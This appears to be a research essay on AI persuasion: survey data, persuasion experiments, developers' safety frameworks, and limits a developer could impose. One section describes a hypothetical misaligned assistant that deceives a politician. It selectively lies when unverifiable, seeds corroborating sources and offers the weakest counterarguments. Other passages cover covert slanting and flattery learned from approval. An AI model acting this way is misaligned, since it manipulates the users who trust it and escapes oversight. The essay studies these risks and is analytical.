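Later evidence supports the premise that people will give AI their time. In a British survey of 2,028 people reported in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, 33% had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. When a companion service went down, posts to its Reddit community rose to more than 30 times the usual rate, and many users described anxiety or other symptoms of withdrawal. These figures show that some users are attached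 to AI, but not that companions change opinions as much as a partner would, which is the part of the forecast most relevant to influence.

In 2023, Burtell and Woodside listed reasons AI might be more or less persuasive than humans. An AI can draft many replies and send the best one, never tires of a difficult person, and can check on a patient's exercise every day when a doctor would wait months. But it has no body or firsthand experience, and people may distrust it and feel less pressure to conform to it than to other people. Choosing among drafts has since made AI more persuasive, though the gains for the best models were modest. Distrust has mattered less than one might have guessed, since labeling a message as AI-written usually doesn't change its effect. Nobody has properly tested the daily check-ins.

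Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in an October 2023 post that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. He gave no mechanism in the post, which Tadepalli reproduces. Altman was right in the narrow sense that models beat experts at persuasion in text conversations while AI still fell short of superhuman general intelligence.

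In the broader sense, the order could easily be the reverse. Linch wrote in December that superhuman persuasion now seemed somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research, following new evidence of how much AI is speeding up that research. Persuasion may come later partly because a model practicing programming can test its code immediately, while checking whether someone has really changed their mind requires a person and, ideally, several months.

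### The adviser who is usually right

Most of these forecasts picture a persuader trying to win someone over. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) disputes this picture. It argues that a highly capable assistant rarely needs to win an argument, because a person who relies on it has every reason to believe it. Its influence then depends on whether the person notices that one claim among hundreds deserves checking.

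The essay's example is a busy politician whose AI tries to turn them against a longtime adviser. The politician once ignored the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI tells the politician that the adviser is disloyal. A think tank's graphs, a colleague's remark and many emails from constituents seem to confirm the claim, but all of them trace in some way to AI. When the politician asks for the case against the claim, the AI gives the weakest counterarguments it can find.

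A simple formula shows why such trust is both natural and risky. If someone starts with no idea how reliable a source is and sees it give n right answers in a row, a standard estimate of the chance that the next is right is

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

After 200 right answers, the estimate is 201 ÷ 202, or 99.5%. This assumes that the next question is like the earlier ones. An assistant that lies only when nobody can check and the lie is worth a lot would have exactly the same record. The 200 answers are therefore good evidence that it is competent but very weak evidence that it is honest about the adviser.

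The essay answers three objections. The first is that governments will adopt AI too slowly for this to matter. The essay replies that adoption is already well underway, including inside the Pentagon. The second is that people are stubborn about beliefs they have reasons to hold. The essay replies that a useful AI gives people reasons to trust it, since a politician who double-checks everything will fall behind rivals who don't, and that most claims can be framed to suit what the listener already thinks. The third is that other people, or other AIs, will expose the lie. The essay argues that this is doubtful because false beliefs have often survived correction, and because the AI may also choose and summarize what the politician reads. A competing AI could help if it had the goal of exposing the lie and was able to do so, but the politician might dismiss the dispute as an ordinary mistake.

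The argument assumes an AI far more capable than today's that is deliberately trying to deceive. Its conclusion is only that such an AI could convince people of somewhat surprising things, and doesn't extend to absurdities such as 1 + 1 = 3. Current evidence supports parts of the argument, since trust in an assistant tends to rise with ordinary use and people are bad at spotting false claims. But so far, consulting AI doesn't seem to leave people worse informed. In a UK AI Security Institute experiment, people who researched political issues with a chatbot improved their knowledge about as much as people who searched the internet, although the institute notes that other studies have found otherwise.

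Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people an assistant that is, say, 75% or 98% accurate and having them use it for several weeks on tasks with checkable answers. They could then measure how often each group accepted a harmless false answer that they couldn't check. If people accepted false answers much more often from the more accurate assistant, a standard persuasion test on people new to the assistant would miss an important part of its influence.

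### Reasons to expect a ceiling

Barnes offers an evolutionary reason to expect limits on persuasion. Our ancestors lost out when others manipulated them, so natural selection should have left few easy ways for a stranger to control what someone does. Historical evidence seems to support this. MKUltra, the CIA's secret research program on mind control, had little success, and only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. The argument is strong for short conversations with untrusted parties but much weaker for friends and advisers, because people have usually benefited from believing them.

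Extra facts also bring diminishing returns. In the 2026 expert comparison, the effect rose by about 2.6 points with each doubling of the number of claims. At that rate, going from 13 points to 26 would take five more doublings, from 37 claims to about 1,200. If each claim were as long as the AI's were, a person would have to read about 56,000 words, which takes nearly four hours.

Strongly held beliefs are another obstacle. Simon argues that people are harder to persuade once they already have a view, and Tadepalli suspects that people who agree to take part in these experiments don't hold their beliefs very strongly. But Linch cites a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Tadepalli describes experiments before national elections in the United States, Canada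 and Poland in which AI shifted voters several times as much as typical political ads do. Firm beliefs evidently make persuasion harder but not impossible, at least when the facts support the AI's case, as they do against most conspiracy theories.

Competition may limit what persuaders achieve even if their skill keeps growing. If two rival campaigns have equally good AI and a voter talks to both, the effects should largely cancel. But the voter may talk to only one of them. Kokotajlo also expects persuasion tools to be unevenly distributed, with larger movements having more money and data to improve theirs. And competition helps only where somebody has a reason to reply, as a rival campaign does. Nobody is paid to contradict an assistant that tells a user not to trust a colleague.

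### Ways past the ceiling

With large-scale practice, models might learn persuasion methods that today's models haven't. Barnes calculates that $100 million would buy five million hours of people's time at $20 an hour, enough for 30 million ten-minute conversations. That is more than 500 times the number used to train the reward model in the 2025 study.

Even that much practice has limits, because people's answers are so noisy. If ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points after accounting for people's initial ratings, detecting a half-point difference between two versions of a persuader would take about 25,000 conversations with each. Thirty million conversations would be enough for about 600 such comparisons. Reinforcement learning can use data more flexibly because it doesn't require a conclusive result from each comparison before moving on. But measuring lasting change would also require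 follow-up surveys, which cost more and lose participants. A company with a popular assistant has plenty of conversations, though it usually doesn't know what its users believed before or afterward.

Voice and video could remove some of the disadvantages that Burtell and Woodside describe. An AI with a realistic face and voice could show warmth, and Barnes suggests that a fake video made for one viewer might sway them even if they knew it could be fake. But the evidence that voice and video would make AI much more persuasive is weak. Political messages have been only slightly more persuasive in video than in text, and Barnes points out that people have long been able to fake photographs without causing too much harm.

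A different argument avoids the limits of human psychology. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to get someone to do something is to find an action that really is in their interest and show them why. A superhuman AI could be far better than any person at finding such actions. Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who gained power in the US Senate partly by rearranging committee assignments so that senators got seats they valued more and owed him for it. With 203 seats, there were 20,503 possible pairs to swap and nearly 1.4 million groups of three. Johnson could consider only a small fraction of them, but an AI that knew what every senator wanted could search them all.

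Skepticism doesn't protect people from this, because each of them is right to accept the deal. The danger is that the AI gains power from every trade, and one person's refusal does almost nothing to prevent it. Binder thinks competing AIs might make people better offers and so limit how much each AI gains, unless the one that starts ahead uses its profits to extend its lead.

This is a good argument that AI's influence could grow very large without rhetorical tricks, but it is less clearly about persuasive skill. Johnson changed senators' choices mostly by changing the deals available to them, whereas the experiments measure how much words alone can change someone's mind. An assistant that can only give advice has fewer deals to offer than one that controls jobs or money.

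### Persuasion in developers' safety frameworks

OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as one of four categories of serious risk, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The April 15, 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* dropped persuasion and tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

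OpenAI said it stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category because persuasion didn't meet its framework's definition of severe harm. Zvi found this unconvincing, since OpenAI is still responsible for its own part even if society also needs to respond. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue. Both readings fit the change, but in practice persuasion is now left to usage policies, which lack the threshold that triggers stronger safeguards for a tracked category.

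The framework may soon change again. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting it, prompted by cybersecurity rather than persuasion. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version.

Google DeepMind has moved in the opposite direction, adding "harmful manipulation" to its framework in September 2025. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the category covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behavior "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes contexts. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on April 17, keeps this as a "critical capability level." Before releasing a model that reaches this level, the company must judge that its safeguards have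 reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It can consider whether other public models are just as capable, so a rival's release could make its own easier to justify.

The April update also introduced lower "tracked" levels, meant to catch significant risks earlier, but none for manipulation. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the manipulation level as exploratory. Its tests measure how much a model changes people's beliefs and behavior (efficacy) and how often it tries manipulative tactics (propensity). Participants are randomly assigned to a model explicitly instructed to manipulate, a model without those instructions, or material that involves no AI.

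DeepMind defines its critical level by the harm a model could do, not by how its persuasive skill compares with people's. A model could therefore be superhuman in a text debate and remain below the critical level, or reach that level without beating any expert. The level also covers only misuse by people with harmful aims, so it would exclude an assistant that had learned to flatter its users because they rewarded flattery, even if its effect on them were just as large.

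Britain has done some of the most extensive government testing. The UK AI Security Institute measures persuasion along with skills in chemistry, biology and cybersecurity, and its staff helped run the largest conversation experiments. It expects future gains in persuasiveness to come more from post-training than from larger models. It acknowledges that its tests in general may underestimate what models can do, partly because it often can't fine-tune companies' models. This matters a good deal for persuasion because an outsider testing the released version might never see what the same model could do after training on its developer's own conversation data.

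## What growing skill implies for the shaping of preferences

The argument that more capable assistants will shape their users' preferences more strongly has six premises.

1. *Models will become more persuasive.* This is likely, because recent models move opinion more than earlier ones did, and better training and prompting still help. The gains from size and from extra claims are shrinking, though.
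2. *Better user models will add to that skill.* The evidence for this is weak. In the largest test, personal data added less than half a point, although nobody has tested a persuader with months of saved conversations.
3. *Users' resistance will not keep pace.* This is probably true, since people rarely spot false claims and get little feedback on the advice they follow. Warnings can halve the effect, but they also make people resist good information.
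4. *Laboratory effects carry over to ordinary use.* They do so only in part. Eight weeks of hidden remarks moved opinion about a tenth as far as one open conversation, but users who ask for advice supply the attention that those remarks lacked.
5. *Changes in opinion extend to changes in preference.* This is plausible, but few experiments can tell a new want from a new belief.
6. *Someone uses the skill, or assistants influence people without anyone intending it.* Companies and campaigns can certainly use it. The evidence on unintended influence is mixed.

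The argument doesn't need premise 2, because growing skill would be enough if the other premises held. It does need premise 5, because assistants that changed only people's beliefs about how to get what they want could redirect many of their choices without changing what they want.

### A user who takes up running

Suppose a user who wants to be healthier asks an assistant about exercise. The assistant explains that running is good for the heart, costs little and fits into half an hour, and the user starts running three times a week. As with the fluoride toothpaste, one way to test whether the user has gained a new want is to take away the belief behind it. If the user would switch to swimming without regret after learning that it does more good, they wanted to run only as a means to better health.

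Six months later, the same user may look forward to each run and be sorry to stop, even if a doctor said that walking was just as healthy. The assistant helped cause this new want, since the user wouldn't have started running otherwise, but the experience of running was the main cause. I would still count this as preference shaping, though indirect. It is hard to object to, so stronger preference shaping isn't bad in itself.

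A survey straight after the conversation would miss this change, because the new preference didn't exist yet. A survey six months later might show that the user had forgotten the assistant's arguments but kept the habit. Persuasion can therefore leave a lasting preference if the person acts on it before it fades.

Getting people to act seems to take more than facts. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a prompt to give information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst of eight at getting signatures, which it raised by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points. An assistant that gets a user to plan a run for Tuesday at seven may do more for their eventual love of running than one that lists the benefits. But signing rose mainly among existing supporters, so most of the effect came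 from helping people act on what they already wanted.

### Moral judgments

Moral dilemmas come closer to separating values from beliefs, because the dilemma fixes the facts. If killing one person is certain to save five, people already know what will happen, so an AI can change their answer only by changing how they weigh the death against the lives saved.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people answer 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, the participants discussed each dilemma with one of two versions of GPT-4o and answered again. One version reasoned from moral rules and the other from the best overall outcome. The researchers scored each person's attachment to rules and concern with outcomes separately, by comparing their answers to dilemmas in which a harmful act does more good than harm with their answers to dilemmas in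 which it doesn't.

After the conversations, people who had talked with the rule-based version scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on rules than the other group, and people who had talked with the outcome-based version scored 0.98 higher on outcomes. Two weeks later, when everyone answered alone again, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73.

After two weeks, 59% and 74% of the two differences remained. About 40% of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after a month, which would mean about 63% after two weeks if it faded at a steady rate. The moral shifts therefore seem to fade about as fast as ordinary changes of opinion. Lyu and colleagues interpret the persistence of these shifts as deep internalization, but the later test used the same 20 dilemmas participants had discussed, and some may have remembered what they decided. New dilemmas would be a better test. However,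 a second experiment found that the shifts extended to judgments of contested social policies, which is harder to explain by memory.

Some people may defer to the AI. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five moved people's judgments even when it came without an argument. Someone who follows a bare recommendation has hardly acquired a new value. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), about a third of participants reversed their judgment on each of two dilemmas after reading a model's counterarguments. The study had no group that read counterarguments written by people, so it can't show whether it mattered that an AI wrote them.

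An assistant can also emphasize a value that the user already holds. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) asked 336 people whether to change US defense spending. Chatbots that framed the subject in terms of particular values changed people's budget choices compared with a neutral chatbot. The researchers controlled the content, so new facts are an unlikely explanation. A person who cares about both security and thrift may instead have given more weight to whichever one the chatbot emphasized.

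### Purchases

The best experiment on consumer choice shows large changes in what people chose but tells us very little about whether their tastes changed. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular e-book readers pick a book from a catalog of about 5,500. The software randomly marked one in five of the displayed books as sponsored. Participants then chose whether to keep their book or take $1, and chose again after learning which books were sponsored.

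| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Change in share keeping their book after learning of the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | −1.2 pp (not significant) |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | −3.2 pp |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | about −5 pp |
| Persuasive chatbot with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | −5.0 pp |
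| Persuasive chatbot with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | about −5 pp |

Between 30% and 39% of each group initially kept their book, and the groups did not differ significantly. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had truly convinced people, since those who had merely gone along with it would have taken the dollar.

That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. Persuasion raised the share choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 points over neutral descriptions, so it changed the choice of about a third of participants. Suppose 35% of people normally keep their book, but only 20% of those whose choice the chatbot changed do so. The share keeping their book would then fall by only 5 points (0.344 × 15), which a comparison of about 400 people per group could easily miss. Most people in every group also preferred a dollar to the book, so few of them can have wanted the book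 very much.

The second choice is a rough test of what happens when the belief is removed. About one in seven people who had kept a book from a persuasive chatbot gave it up when they learned of the sponsorship. Much of this may be annoyance rather than a corrected belief, because the share of people keeping the sponsored book also fell by 3.2 points with the chatbot that described the books neutrally and didn't argue for any of them.

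Judging by their tactics, the chatbots seem to have influenced choices mostly by changing what readers believed about the books. The tactics that best predicted a sponsored choice were raising doubts about the other books and describing them briefly and flatly. A reader can still want an absorbing novel but change their mind about which novel that is. To test for a change in taste, researchers could have the chatbot favor one genre, then offer readers a second free book weeks later without a chatbot. If the readers still chose that genre more often than a control group, their tastes would have changed.

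Premise 5 therefore has some support for moral judgments, and remains open for tastes. None of these experiments measured long-term goals.

### Influence without instructions to persuade

An assistant can favor one side of an issue without trying to convince its user. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had 1,506 Americans write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others saw suggested sentences from a GPT-3 model set to favor one side. In a later survey, 45% of those whose assistant favored social media said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Each version of the assistant moved opinion by about 0.2 standard deviations.

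Participants wrote most of their sentences without using the suggestions, and few noticed the slant. The assistant's suggestions seemed unbalanced to 10% of people who shared its view and 30% of those who didn't.

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues studied 2,582 participants' attitudes on subjects such as standardized testing and the death penalty, and found a larger effect with newer models. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports a shift of nearly half a point on a five-point scale, or up to 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which is about as much as a persuasive conversation achieves. Reading the same arguments as a list had less effect than writing alongside the assistant. Even the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggestions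 moved toward the assistant's side.

Warning people about the bias beforehand did not reduce the shift, although similar warnings halve the effect of persuasive chatbots. This may be because people partly infer their opinions from what they have written, and a warning about the AI gives them no reason to doubt their own words. Dolan lists other possible explanations, including that the suggested arguments come to mind more easily afterward. The study did not measure whether the shift lasted.

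The researchers slanted these assistants on purpose, so the experiments don't show that ordinary ones have the same effect. But studies of unmodified models have also found shifts in opinion. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) found that models with no instructions to persuade moved American voters toward Joe Biden, whom the models' answers tended to favor over Donald Trump. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which chatbots' answers to simple questions about history shifted people's social and political opinions. Even accurate answers had this effect, as Dolan reports in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026).

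*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found no such effect when voters discussed a policy issue with a model that had no instructions to take a side. The result was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. When the same models were told to argue for one side, they moved attitudes by more than 10 points compared with the uninstructed conversations. The findings may conflict because a model's default answers favor one side more on some subjects than on others. Comparing two candidates may bring out a consistent lean that discussing one policy doesn't.

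An AI's answer can influence people even without an argument. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a slightly biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer 33% of the time when the AI's differed, compared with 0.3% when it matched. Over hundreds of rounds, their own judgments also became more biased.

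Premise 6 is therefore true, but unintended influence only weakly supports the conclusion that influence will grow. Unintended influence depends on how slanted the answers are and how often people see them, and a more capable model may well be less slanted. It would grow if people relied more on better models, or if training on approval taught those models to influence their users.

### Three projections for one preference

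A rough calculation shows how the premises combine. Take how much people want to run for its own sake, on a scale from 0 to 100, and suppose that an assistant argues for running whenever a user discusses exercise with it. Extending the product formula for realized influence gives

change in preference = share of users who discuss exercise × change in opinion per conversation × share of that change that reaches wants × share left at the end of the year

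The numbers below are an illustration and not a forecast.

| | Starting point | Skill grows alone | Tailoring starts to matter | Assistant becomes the main adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who discuss exercise with it | 20% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Change in opinion per conversation (points) | 10 | 13 | 16 | 16 |
| Share that reaches wants | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Share left at the end of the year | 15% | 15% | 15% | 40% |
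| Average change in preference (points) | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.02 |

In the first three columns, users have one full conversation early in the year. The effects of 10 and 13 points are close to what leading models achieved in the 2025 and 2026 experiments on political opinion, and 15% is close to the share of the AI's effect that remained after about ten months in the expert comparison. The 3 points added for tailoring are seven times the measured gain. In the last column, users return to the subject every month, so their latest conversation is a month old when the year ends and 40% of its effect remains. Earlier conversations add nothing. The 20% of the effect that reaches users' wants is a guess, because no experiment has measured it.

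Raising only the effect per conversation, from 10 to 16 points, increases the starting result from 0.06 to 0.10. Raising only the share that lasts, to 40%, increases it to 0.16, and raising only the share of users who discuss exercise, to 80%, increases it to 0.24. With the other inputs unchanged, the result would range from zero if none of the change in opinion reached people's wants to 0.30 if all of it did, so the share that reaches wants is the most important unknown. But there is no particular reason to expect that share to grow as models improve, whereas people may well come to rely on assistants more. In the last column, greater reliance multiplies the result by almost 11, while skill and tailoring together multiply it by 1.6.

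People may be easier to persuade when they trust their adviser, but the last column doesn't assume this. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, hidden persuasion moved people who trusted the assistant by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

The calculation also leaves out habits. If one user in a hundred took up running and came to want it 50 points more, that alone would raise the average by half a point, about eight times the starting result.

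### What a developer could limit

Removing the aim to persuade would do the most to limit AI's influence on preferences. Among the book buyers, replacing instructions to persuade with neutral descriptions cut the share choosing sponsored books from 61.2% to 26.8%, while the warning and labels made no significant difference. A developer can choose not to give its assistant that aim and forbid businesses that build on its model from adding it. Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendations from commercial goals and having outsiders audit the instructions. Auditing the answers would help too, since, as Velez and colleagues point out, covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes. Those audits could also find a slant that nobody intended.

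On present evidence, limiting user data would reduce political persuasion only slightly, and it would make personal advice worse. Without data about a user's bad knee, for example, an assistant might recommend running. A narrower rule would let the assistant use such facts to choose its advice, but would forbid it from using inferences about a person's insecurities to pressure them into following that advice. This rule would be hard to enforce when the model makes those inferences internally without writing them out.

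Limiting the AI to shorter, slower replies would also help, since this erased its lead over coached debaters in the comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues. But the limit would make the AI less useful to people who want a detailed answer, and it may do less to reduce the AI's influence on behavior, since information wasn't what drove people to sign petitions.

Frequency matters a great deal in the projections, but limiting how many questions users can ask would make an assistant much less useful. A developer could instead limit how often the assistant raises a subject unasked. It could also have a writing tool withhold suggestions until the user has drafted a paragraph, which researchers could easily test against the warnings that failed. Mor Naaman, who worked on both writing-assistant studies, takes a similar approach and uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts, according to Science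 News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.
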